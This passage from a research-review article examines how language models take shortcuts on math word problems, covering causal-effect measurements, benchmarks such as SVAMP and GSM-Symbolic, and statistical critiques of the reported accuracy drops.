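# Spurious Correlations in Language Models' Numerical Reasoning: Causal Tests and Reliability

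## What a spurious correlation is in a numerical problem

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Language models learn from text, and text about numbers has many such features. Certain words tend to go with certain operations, and some numbers turn up as answers far more often than others. A model that bases its answer on such a feature is taking a shortcut. The answer is right as long as the feature agrees with the arithmetic, which it does in most ordinary exercises. Researchers study shortcuts mainly on math word problems, which are short stories that state some quantities and ask for a number, because the correct computation is rarely in dispute and an experimenter can change the story without changing the computation.

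### From text to a number

A language model receives a number as tokens, the pieces into which a fixed procedure cuts all text, rather than as a quantity. How a number splits depends on the model family. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. A Qwen model therefore reads "1207" as four tokens. A tokenizer that cuts chunks of three from the left splits it into "120" and "7", which makes it harder to line up the units digit with that of another number. The same paper cites experiments in which this left-to-right chunking lowered arithmetic accuracy and splitting into single digits raised it.

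Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which passes through a stack of layers. Two kinds of component add to it in every layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so that the state at the end of a question can pick up the quantities stated at the beginning. Feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time and transform what is already there. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as a sum, which in plain notation is

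h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program draws one token from this distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, and then repeats the process with that token added to the text.

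Training rewards a high probability for the right next token, but it leaves open how the model's layers arrive at that probability. They might store the phrase "three plus two is five" or carry out something that deserves the name of addition. Only experiments can settle which, and the answer may differ from one problem to the next. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) therefore goes further than the mechanism warrants in concluding that a language model cannot calculate at all. It holds that a model given "three plus two is" does not compute anything and has merely learned that "five" usually comes next.

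### The word "more"

The correct answer to "Tom has 5 more apples than Ann. Tom has 12. How many does Ann have?" is 7. In school exercises, "more" usually signals addition, but a solver who adds whenever the word appears will answer 17. For a model with single-digit tokens, the two answers differ at the first token, which is "7" for the correct answer and "1" for 17.

Here the link between "more" and addition is the spurious correlation, and adding because of "more" is the shortcut. A correlation can exist in a set of exercises without a particular solver using it as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested for shortcuts in text classifiers, which do no arithmetic, on the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (an odds ratio of 2.86), but this doesn't show whether a given classifier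 uses the word. So they edited such features out of the sentences while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the predictions changed. The test confirmed nine of ten candidate features as shortcuts for the classifier BERT, but only six for RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data.

People take the "more" shortcut too. *Pedagoška vizija / A Pedagogical Vision* discusses a problem about Mary's and Kate's cookies that is nearly identical to the one above, and notes that the most common error is to apply whatever operation the cue word suggests. An even starker example is the question of how old a captain is if his ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. Strohmaier and colleagues recount that in the original French study, 78% of first- and second-graders combined the two numbers into an age.

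An accuracy score is a poor way to detect reliance on a spurious correlation. Suppose a test has 100 problems with the word "more", of which 95 call for addition. A solver who always adds, and adds correctly, scores 95. Another solver who reads every problem properly but makes calculation errors in five of them also scores 95. The difference shows only on problems where "more" calls for subtraction, where the first solver scores zero and the second still gets about 95% right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem with pictures of moons and stars, which a network can sort by shape, by the number of white pixels or by their position in the frame. If position goes with shape in both the training and test pictures, the test score cannot show which rule the network follows. Finding out requires test data that differ from the training data in a known way. A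 standard network trained on this toy task learned position.

### Changing one factor at a time

A causal graph makes "in a known way" precise. It is a drawing in which each node is a factor and each arrow means that one factor influences another. Three nodes are enough for the apple problem:

```
            operation
            /       \
           v         v
     key word -----> model's answer
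```

In the graph, an arrow runs from the operation to the key word because an author who wants an addition exercise will tend to write "more". Another runs from the operation to the answer when the model works out who has what. The bottom arrow, from the key word to the answer, is the shortcut. In ordinary exercises the answer will vary with the key word with or without the shortcut, because the operation affects both. This makes the operation a confounder, a third factor that influences two others.

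An intervention removes the confounding. The experimenter sets the key word and holds the operation fixed, so any change in the answer must be the effect shown by the bottom arrow. Comparing existing problems that contain "more" with problems that do not would leave the confounding in place, because the two groups would also differ in their operations, and probably in length and difficulty.

*Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 500 pairs of new word problems that differed in only one sentence. For example, given that Alice has 5 apples, one version read "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" and the other "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob". The facts and the answer are the same, but in the second version "more" suggests addition when the problem requires subtraction. All eight open models, from the LLaMA2,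 Mistral and Mixtral families, did worse on the misleading version. With a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer, LLaMA2 13B Chat's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 28.6%, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct's from 85.4% to 71.6%. When the models had to answer immediately, the gaps were much smaller, partly because accuracy was already low. Mixtral Instruct's gap (23.4% against 21.8%) could be due to chance.

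So the wording causes errors in these models. It is less certain that the word "more" is responsible, because the swap also reverses the order of the two names. The misleading version has to be rearranged before computing the answer, and psychologists have long suspected that children make mistakes at this extra step. A model might make mistakes there too, without using any rule about "more". Counting how many wrong answers equal the sum of the two numbers would help distinguish these explanations, which accuracy alone cannot do.

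Interventions can change the numbers in a problem as well as the words. In *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) used a larger graph with separate nodes for the surface text, the operations, the operands (the numbers they act on), the correct result and the model's prediction. In one of their problems, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. Replacing 12 and 13 with 5 and 20 leaves the correct result at 25, so if the model's prediction changes, it must have responded to the particular numbers by some route that bypasses the result. Replacing them with 5 and 30 changes the correct result to 35, so the prediction should change too. A robust solver passes both tests, and Stolfo and colleagues quantified both responses as formal effect sizes for thirteen GPT models. Activation patching applies the same logic inside the network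 by replacing a hidden state from one run with that from another.

### Problems without their questions

*Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving* (2017) reported that the verb "give" occurred only with subtraction in the standard collections of arithmetic problems. Solvers at the time linked the two and got every "give" problem right, because the test problems had the same pattern as the training problems. They failed on a problem in which giving led to addition.

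Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) made the issue widely known with *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* They took three solvers trained on complete problems and tested them on problems with the question deleted, leaving only the story. A solver should fail when there is no question to answer. The best one, Graph2Tree, still produced the expected answer for 77.7% of the problems in the MAWPS collection, compared with 88.7% when the question was included. On ASDiv-A, which is more varied, it scored 64.4% without the question and 82.2% with it. Always guessing the most common form of equation would have scored about 20%.

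They also built a solver that had no access to word order and treated each problem as a bag of words. It reached 77.9% accuracy on MAWPS and 51.2% on ASDiv-A. Its internal weights showed that it often relied on a single word. In one problem, John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses. The solver put all its weight on "every" and correctly multiplied the two numbers. When the problem instead gave a total of 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, the solver again put its weight on "every" and wrongly multiplied 3 by 24.

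These results are strong evidence of a flaw in the problem collections, and somewhat weaker evidence against the solvers. A story that mentions 3 letters per house and 8 houses suggests only one sensible question, so a solver can guess it. A solver that succeeds without the question may still use it when it is present. Patel and colleagues found that Graph2Tree, when given the full problems, solved 63.3% of the ASDiv-A problems it had failed without the question, which it could hardly have done without using the question. It scored 92.8% on the problems it could solve without the question, so these easier problems raised its overall score.

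To address this, Patel and colleagues built a new test, SVAMP (Simple Variations on Arithmetic Math word Problems), by writing 1,000 variants of 100 ASDiv-A problems by hand. Some variants ask a different question about the same story. Others change the information so that a different operation is needed, reorder the phrases, or add an irrelevant statement. None needs more than two operations, and a fourth-grader should be able to solve them. Graph2Tree scored 43.8% on SVAMP and 30.8% with the questions removed. The second score is low, as Patel and colleagues stress, but it is still 70% of the first, compared with 78% on ASDiv-A. The solver did not depend on the question much more than it had on ASDiv-A, but its guesses were wrong more often.

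Those solvers were small networks that output an equation. Current language models solve nearly all of SVAMP, and most of the remaining errors come from faults in the benchmark itself. Strohmaier and colleagues gave 100 of its problems to several OpenAI models and judged about 92% of the answers from GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 acceptable, but they considered 9 of the 100 problems nonsensical. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 300 SVAMP problems, removed 27 and corrected the official answers to 3 more. One of those 3 problems states that "you had 14 bags" of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but its official answer was 2. Such faults accounted for about three quarters of the apparent model errors. On the 273 sound problems, OpenAI's o1 at its high setting made no errors. A perfect score on this public test from 2021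 rules out the crude shortcuts that made Graph2Tree fail, but not shortcuts that the test never provoked.

### Four causes of a wrong number

A shortcut is only one possible reason for a model to get a sound problem wrong. In a version of the Tom and Ann problem with larger numbers, Tom has 1,207 apples, which is 512 more than Ann has, so Ann has 695. The table lists four ways a model could miss that answer, each with an invented wrong answer and a change that would help expose the cause.

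| Cause | A wrong answer it might produce | A change that helps to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1,719, the sum | State the same facts without "more": the error goes away |
| Calculation slip | 795, from a forgotten borrow | Ask for 1,207 − 512 with no story: the error remains |
| Memorised answer | 7, from a familiar version with 12 and 5 | Change the numbers: the answer fails to follow |
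| Random variation | 695 in most runs, something else in others | Repeat the identical question: the error comes and goes |

Calculation slips are common when a model has no room to write out its work. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested eight frontier models on nine kinds of calculation and found that they depend heavily on long written reasoning. But some errors only look like slips. Vendrow and colleagues asked the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet how many 6-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students. The model correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then said that a fraction of a bus is impossible and rounded up to 738. It made this error on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Rounding up is a heuristic, a simple rule that suits most bus problems, but the model applied it to an answer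 that was already a whole number.

Memory is also hard to classify, because a model can recall a method as well as an answer. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) describes problems in which people work together, where output depends on the number of people. It rewrites them so that the people walk together, where the distance doesn't depend on that number. Of the wrong answers to the rewritten problems, 52.8% still used the number of people in the calculation. Testing the model with new numbers alone would not have exposed this error, because the recalled method can be applied to any numbers.

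Sampling each token introduces random variation into a model's answers. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) notes that ChatGPT-4 frequently gave different answers to the same question under identical conditions. If an experimenter asks a question once, changes a word, and asks once more, a different answer is therefore very weak evidence that the word mattered. Partly for this reason, Strohmaier and colleagues put every problem to every model five times. Opedal and colleagues always took the most probable token, which removes the random variation within a problem. Results still depend on which problems happen to be sampled, and only large numbers of matched pairs reduce that variation.

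Reading a model's written solutions may be a quicker way to sort errors than running experiments, but it doesn't identify what caused them. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) classifies errors this way on a large scale, and finds that "misunderstanding of problem requirements" fell from 11.93% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 4.83% for o1-mini. A solution that wrongly adds 512 to 1,207 would get this label whether the model had followed the word "more", recalled the method of another problem or sampled an unlucky token early on.

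## Measuring how numbers and wording cause an answer

Changing a problem to see whether the answer changes is informative only if the experimenter knows beforehand which changes should matter. Stolfo and colleagues specified this for math word problems, using a causal graph and a set of effect sizes. The final version of their paper appeared in July 2023, and newer models have long since superseded the ones it tested, which run from GPT-2 to the first LLaMA, so its measurements are out of date. The method is still in use, though, and the main difficulty in interpreting its results affects any test that counts changed answers.

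### The graph

A word problem in this framework consists of a template T, which is the story with its numbers left blank, and the operands N that fill the blanks. The template specifies the operations O needed to solve the problem. It also contains the surface wording S, which is everything in the text that has no bearing on the operations. For example, if Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, N is (12, 13) and O is addition. S includes Mark's name, the trees, and the order and length of the sentences. O and N together determine the correct result G, which is 25 here. The last node, R, is the model's answer.

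```
Wanted routes:     T → O → G → R      N → G → R
Unwanted routes:   T → S → R          N → R          T → O → R
```

The wanted routes describe a solver who first extracts the operations from the story and then applies them to the numbers. Stolfo and colleagues use this solver as a standard for models, without claiming that people really work this way. By that standard, the story and the numbers should affect a model's answer only by changing the correct result.

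A good solver therefore needs both sensitivity, meaning that its answer changes when the correct result changes, and robustness, meaning that its answer stays the same when the correct result stays the same. Neither is much use alone, since a model that answers 20 to every problem is perfectly robust and a model that picks numbers at random is almost perfectly sensitive.

### Total and direct effects

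The two effect sizes come from general work on causality. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) explains them using a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also lowers the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which promotes it. The total causal effect combines both effects, while the direct causal effect is the pill's effect when pregnancy is held constant.

In a word problem, the operands take the place of the pill and the correct result takes the place of pregnancy:

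TCE(N on R) = average of δ(P, P′) over new operands

DCE(N → R) = average of δ(P, P′) over new operands that give the same G

TCE and DCE are the total and direct causal effects, P and P′ are the model's probability distributions over answers before and after the change, and δ measures the distance between them. The template stays the same in both cases.

To test the effect of the text, the experimenter keeps the operands and swaps the template. This measures the total effect of T on R if the new template uses a different operation, and the direct effect of S on R if it uses the same one. The table shows one pair of problems from Stolfo and colleagues for each effect.

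| Effect | Before | After | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, operands | 87 candies shared among 29 friends | 35 candies shared among 5 friends | 3, then 7 |
| Direct, operands | 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each | 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each | 130 both times |
| Total, template | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles; how many has Charles? | Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 | 17, then 29 |
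| Direct, wording | 6 cases with 17 T-shirts each | 6 tickets per ride for each of 17 friends | 102 both times |

The operation was the only factor that the researchers could not change by itself, because any text that calls for subtraction rather than addition also differs in its wording. Instead, they compared the total effect of the template with the direct effect of the wording. If the total effect is much larger, the operation probably affects the model's answer.

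### Two measures of a changed answer

The simpler choice for δ is the change of prediction, which is 1 if the intervention changes the model's most probable answer and 0 if it doesn't. Its average over many pairs is the share of pairs in which the answer changed. It doesn't depend on whether either answer was correct.

The other measure, relative change in confidence, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct results. With g for the correct result before the change and g′ for the correct result after it:

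Δ = (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g)

Δ′ = (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′)

relative change in confidence = (Δ + Δ′) / 2

Suppose a model gives 25 a probability of 0.6 in a problem where Mark has 12 trees and plants 13. The experimenter changes the numbers to 10 and 15, so g and g′ are both 25, and the probability falls to 0.4. Then Δ is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, Δ′ is −0.2/0.6 = −0.333, and the relative change in confidence is (0.5 − 0.333)/2 = 0.083. If 25 is still the most probable answer, the change of prediction is 0.

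Changing the numbers to 12 and 20 makes the correct result 32. If the probability of 25 falls from 0.6 to 0.05 and that of 32 rises from 0.02 to 0.5, then Δ is 11, Δ′ is 24, and the relative change in confidence is 17.5. The change of prediction is 1.

The two results are so far apart partly because of the formula. When the correct result stays the same and its probability goes from a to b, the formula reduces to (a − b)²/(2ab). This depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.06 to 0.04 also gives 0.083, and a rise counts as much as a fall. When the correct result changes, a tiny probability in a denominator can make the value enormous. For example, if a weak model lowers the probability of 25 from 0.03 to 0.001 and raises that of 32 from 0.001 to 0.03, its relative change in confidence is 29, even if its most probable answer is 13 both times.

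### Results for GPT and LLaMA models

Stolfo and colleagues took 437 two-operand templates and 307 three-operand templates from the ASDiv-A, MAWPS and SVAMP collections. They kept only questions that begin with "How many" and turned each into an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is". The model had to give the answer as the next token, so it could not write out any reasoning first. All numbers were whole and between 1 and 300, so that the GPT models could express each as a single token.

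The thirteen GPT models were five sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion, GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, and four versions of GPT-3 (Instruct, Curie, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003). Most models received 500 pairs of problems per template for each effect, but GPT-NeoX and the GPT-3 models received only 20 because of the cost. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens, so the confidence figures for GPT-3 are approximate.

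The smallest GPT-2 models hardly responded to any intervention. The models from GPT-2 Medium to GPT-Neo responded more, but about equally to changes that altered the result and changes that preserved it. The total effect of the operands, measured by relative change in confidence, was 30 times the direct effect in GPT-J and 1,000 times in GPT-NeoX, but the two effects were nearly equal when measured by change of prediction. Probability apparently moved towards the right answer in these two models, but seldom far enough to make it the most probable one.

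Robustness can be a misleading sign of skill at addition. Across all sums up to 50, the distilled version of GPT-2 gave higher probability to the results 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 than to others, whichever operands produced them. This bias toward round numbers, rather than skill at addition, made its responses to those sums consistent.

GPT-3 Davinci was a large improvement. Measured by change of prediction, Davinci-003 had a direct effect of 0.17 for the operands. Stolfo and colleagues report an 84% difference between that and the total effect, so the total effect must have been close to 1. The model changed its answer nearly every time it should have, and about one time in six when it should not have. For the text, the difference was 76%. The Davinci models responded at least as much to irrelevant wording as to changes in the numbers that preserved the result, while the models without instruction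 tuning (extra training to follow instructions) responded more to the numbers. Measured by confidence, Davinci had the highest direct effect of all the models, so it seems to have given the same answer with very different degrees of certainty.

Stolfo and colleagues then tested LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, as well as Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 7B. The gap between total and direct effect widened as LLaMA grew. The gap did not depend on size alone, since it was 9.0 percentage points for LLaMA 7B and only 5.2 for the larger GPT-NeoX. Alpaca's gap was 9.5 points, hardly better than LLaMA 7B's. Alpaca's total and direct effects were both smaller, so it had gained robustness mostly by changing its answers less often in general.

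With three operands, Davinci's advantage largely disappeared. The direct effect of the operands on Davinci-003 rose from 0.17 to 0.87, so the model changed its answer in 87% of the pairs that had the same correct result.

### Bad arithmetic looks the same

The value of 0.87 does not by itself show that the model was responding to familiar numbers instead of doing the sum, because a model that calculates badly will also change its answer when the operands change but the correct result stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues describe the direct route from operands to answer as a spurious correlation, which might come from how often particular numbers occur in training text.

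A small calculation shows how much this can account for. Imagine a model that gets a share a of its problems right, makes its errors independently, and never gives the same wrong answer twice. In a pair with the same correct result, its answer stays the same only if it is right both times, so

direct effect = 1 − a²

An imaginary model that uses no shortcut would have a direct effect of 0.17 at 91% accuracy and 0.87 at 36% accuracy, the same two values as Davinci-003. Its total effect is 1 in both cases, so the gap between its total and direct effects is a², the square of its accuracy. The formula can't be used to work out Davinci-003's actual accuracy, because real errors cluster in difficult templates and some wrong answers recur. It does show that a drop in accuracy could produce the whole increase in Davinci-003's direct effect.

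There is good reason to think accuracy did drop. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested the closely related Davinci-002 on several parts of MAWPS, one of the collections that supplied the templates. When it had to answer at once, the model solved 74.6% and 72.2% of the problems in two parts that need no multi-step calculation, but only 17.7% in MultiArith, which does. After the instruction "Let's think step by step", it solved 78.7% of MultiArith. The model could evidently work out what most of these problems required, but it usually couldn't reach the number in a single step, as it had to in the causal test.

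Newer models have the same weakness when they answer immediately. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested setting up a calculation separately from carrying it out. They used Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion. One problem was to find what Weng earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. The models had to give the number in one condition, the expression 12 × (50/60) in a second, and the same expression with letters in place of the numbers in a third. In a fourth, they were given the expression and had to evaluate it. Without written reasoning, the models made more errors evaluating expressions than writing them. Written reasoning raised the four largest models' accuracy by an average of 58.7 percentage points when they evaluated expressions, but by only 6.7 when they wrote expressions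 with letters.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that poor scores on altered word problems may reflect arithmetic errors more than failures of reasoning. That is plausible for models that answer immediately, but calculation was not their only problem. Llama-3 8B gave the correct expression with letters only 45.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5 32B 76.8%. Also, a model that can write an expression on request may not use it when asked for the number.

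Stolfo and colleagues found that, across templates, accuracy (here, having the correct result among the ten most probable answers) correlated positively with the total effects, at 0.24 for operands and 0.49 for text, and negatively with the direct effects, at −0.26 for operands and −0.36 for wording. They take this as support for the framework, since better models should be more sensitive and more robust. It supports the objection equally well, because templates with more errors will have larger direct effects whatever causes the errors. The correlations are also modest, so accuracy in this sense leaves much of the variation in the effects unexplained.

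As with the word "more", the wrong answers themselves would help distinguish a shortcut from a slip, for example if many of them repeat an operand or are round numbers. The change of prediction omits this information because it records only whether two answers differ.

### A result that nobody can set

The graph also has a problem that better arithmetic would not fix. In Pearl's analysis, one way to estimate a direct effect is to run an experiment that randomises both the cause and the intermediate factor. For the pill, that would mean controlling pregnancy separately from the medication. This is impossible for a word problem, because the operands and the operation determine the correct result. For example, no experimenter can write an addition problem with the operands 12 and 13 and the correct result 30.

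Stolfo and colleagues instead picked new operands from those that give the old result. This is a legitimate intervention, and it tests whether the answer depends on anything besides the correct result, but it cannot separately measure the wanted route through G. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect doesn't recover it either. Pearl shows that this subtraction works in linear systems, but an answer that flips from one number to another is not linear. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) acknowledge the same limit in their own work, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*. They say they are most interested in the effect through the correct answer, but they compare the total and direct effects instead.

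The arrow from G to R is also odd, because the correct result isn't written in the problem and so can't affect the model directly. The model can respond to it only by working it out from the story and the operands. The operands therefore affect the answer through the model's own calculation, which may go wrong. If it does, the error appears in the graph as an effect along N → R, the arrow meant for spurious correlations, as there is no separate arrow for the difficulty of the calculation.

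Fixing the result also restricts the choice of operands, and the restriction differs by operation. Among positive whole numbers up to 300, 24 ordered pairs add up to 25 and 275 have a difference of 25. Only 8 multiply to 130, and only 1 × 23 and 23 × 1 give a product of 23. An average over templates therefore mixes very different interventions. It also can't isolate the effect of one operand, because replacing 12 + 13 with 10 + 15 makes one number smaller and the other larger, and either change could be responsible for a new answer. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs* discusses this as a general problem for any whole determined by its parts, and recommends deciding first whether the analysis is about the whole or the parts.

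Nobody can list every way of telling a story, so researchers have to average the direct effect of S over the templates they have. Here the templates were English "How many" questions from three related collections. Each swap replaced the entire story, so if the answer changes between the T-shirts and the roller coaster, the cause could be a single word, the sentence structure or the subject. Some changes may be justified, because if one of SVAMP's faulty problems has the wrong official operation, a swap meant to preserve the result may alter it. Random numbers can also make a sound template unrealistic, as with the school that has 65 buildings and two classrooms in each.

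Finally, the problems were public, so the models may have seen them during training, which Stolfo and colleagues name as a key limitation. Filling the templates with new numbers prevents a model from recalling the answers, but it could still recall the methods. As a control, they removed the questions and found that the total and direct effects became about equal, as they would be under random guessing. They infer that memorised patterns in the templates did not affect their measurements. However, the control does not rule out memorisation, because removing the questions also removed the unfinished statements at the end, which signal that a number should come next. Without that signal, a model might fail even if it remembered the template.

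### What later studies changed

Rozanova and colleagues have since extended the framework from arithmetic to textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "There's a cat on the pc" implies "There's a cat on the machine", but "There's a cat on the tree" does not imply "There's a cat on the fruit tree". They swapped such word pairs within a fixed sentence. Some swaps changed the correct answer and others did not. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) presents the framework again as a chapter.

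A small BERT model changed its answer in 35.0% of the cases where it should have and 34.1% of those where it should not have. For a larger model, RoBERTa trained on the MNLI collection, the figures were 61.3% and 34.3%. Further training on a collection of logic exercises improved them to 75.4% and 27.6% but cut the model's accuracy on MNLI from 94.1% to 66.8%. The version with the better benchmark score was therefore worse on both causal measures. The surrounding sentence had little effect on its answers, which made it the most robust of all the models to irrelevant changes in that sentence but also the least sensitive to relevant ones, such as negation.

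Opedal and colleagues, several of whom were on the original team, made changes that answer some of the objections. They generated new problems, which reduces the risk that a model has seen them in training. They also compared accuracy between the two versions of each problem instead of counting changed answers. A model that makes random errors will often be right on one version and wrong on the other, but equally often in each direction, so the difference in accuracy averages out to zero. Under the change of prediction, each of these flips would count as an effect.

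In one test, Opedal and colleagues kept the story and the correct result the same and changed only the numbers, so that one version required carrying or borrowing a digit and the other did not. In the framework's terms, this test measures a direct effect of the operands, but the effect reflects difficulty rather than a spurious correlation. When the models had to answer immediately, the four LLaMA2 models were 4.8 to 7.0 percentage points less accurate with carrying, while the difference for the Mistral and Mixtral models was less than two points. With written reasoning, the differences went in both directions. Opedal and colleagues conclude that the models lack the carry effect seen in children, though the LLaMA2 results are at least weak evidence of one.

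Wording had a much clearer influence. The test used pairs of problems with the same numbers and calculations, in which people either gave things to one another or had more or fewer things than one another. With written reasoning, LLaMA2 13B Chat solved 79.4% of the problems about giving and 48.0% of those about comparing, while Mixtral 8x7B Instruct solved 98.2% and 83.8%, respectively. Bad arithmetic cannot explain these gaps, since the calculations were identical. The base version of Mistral 7B did better on comparing, solving 58.8% of those problems and 49.8% of the ones about giving. Comparisons may be harder to interpret, so even the large gaps do not establish that the models relied on a spurious correlation.

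Researchers who change the numbers in benchmark problems have begun to measure calculation difficulty. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, adds up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. It then tests whether a higher total goes with lower accuracy, and whether altered problems remain harder after accounting for the size of the numbers. The total is a rough measure of difficulty because it depends only on the product of the numbers, so 13 × 10 and 26 × 5 count as equally hard.

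Simple templates like those of 2023 would reveal little about current models, since o3 and GPT-5 solved standard word problems almost perfectly in Strohmaier and colleagues' tests. If two versions of a problem have the same correct result and a model is right 99% of the time on each version, its answer can change in at most 2% of such pairs. Any larger direct effect has to come from problems that the model still gets wrong.

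## Changing the numbers in benchmark problems

Current models rarely fail on problems with only two or three numbers, so researchers have looked for number-related shortcuts in longer problems. They usually take these from GSM8K, a 2021 collection of about 8,500 grade-school math problems, of which 1,319 form the test set. A typical problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The collection is public and widely used, so a model's training data may include the test problems and their answers.

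To test whether a model recalls answers or depends on particular numbers, a researcher can keep a problem's story and operations, change the names or numbers, recompute the correct answer, and compare the model's accuracy on the changed and original problems. A model that recalls answers or depends on particular numbers should do worse on the changed problems. Unlike a measurement of the direct causal effect, this experiment lets the correct result change, and it counts correct answers rather than changes in the model's answers.

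### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment of this kind. It turned 100 randomly chosen problems from the GSM8K test set into templates. In one original problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 62 − 48 = 14 balls. The template leaves blanks for Sophie's name, the relative and the numbers. A program fills them from set ranges, making sure the toys add up to the total.

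Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 50 variants of each template, for a total of 5,000 questions. They divided these into 50 sets of 100, with one variant of every template in each set. The models ranged from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

Most models did worse on the variants. Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on the 100 originals and an average of 79.1% on the variant sets. Phi-3 Medium fell from 89% to 82.5%, and Mathstral 7B from 80% to 74.0%, but GPT-4o's score barely changed (95% and 94.9%). Changing only the names left accuracy close to the original level, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Scores also varied between variant sets, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5 Mini.

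From this and other tests, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. They also suggested that some GSM8K test questions had leaked into that data. A leak would explain the drop, which would then be weak evidence about reasoning. If Gemma 2 9B had memorised some of the original problems, its 87% would be inflated, and 79.1% would be the more accurate score because the model could not simply recall the answers to the changed problems.

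Some models also improved, although the paper states that all of them declined. In its results table, Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 74% to 74.6% and o1-mini from 93% to 94.5%. Some entries look like copying errors, because in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, both models have the same average and standard deviation on the variants. For instance, Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version both average 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The largest drop in the table, 24.4 points for Gemma 7B, is therefore very doubtful, and in a later rerun the drop was 0.3 points.

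Mirzadeh and colleagues also made longer variants of the problems, for example by adding a third price band to one about the cost of a phone call. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell to 68.1% with one added clause and 41.8% with two, while o1-preview still scored 94.0% with two. The added clauses require more operations, so these results reflect harder problems rather than changed numbers.

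### How much of the drop is chance

The variation between sets needs no special explanation. Suppose a model has a 79.1% chance of solving each of 100 questions. Its score will then vary from set to set by luck alone, with a standard deviation of

√(0.791 × 0.209 / 100) = 0.041, or 4.1 points

Gemma 2 9B's actual standard deviation was smaller, at 3.0 points, as one would expect if it nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others. The best and worst of 50 random scores typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or about 13.5 points here. So we learn nothing from the reported gap of more than 12 points beyond the fact that the model gets about a fifth of the questions wrong. As Mirzadeh and colleagues point out, a solver with perfect understanding would show no variation. But the scores of any solver that fails on some variants and not on others will vary, whatever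 the reason for its errors.

The drop itself is harder to dismiss, but it is still uncertain, mostly because there are only 100 originals against 5,000 variants. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a difference of 5 or 6 points could easily be due to chance. Writing more variants of the same templates would not help. The declines in 21 of 25 models are not 21 independent confirmations either, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, all the models would seem to decline.

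In their significance test, Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original problems as a fixed value and asked whether the 50 variant scores differed from it. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that the original problems are also a sample, so the test should allow for chance variation in both the original and variant scores. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions. They add that extensive statistical testing would contribute little to their main point, although that point depends partly on the drop being real.

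Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez went further in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (May 2026) by running 20 of the open models again. They analysed the answers with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts whether a model gets a question right:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + template + b × variant

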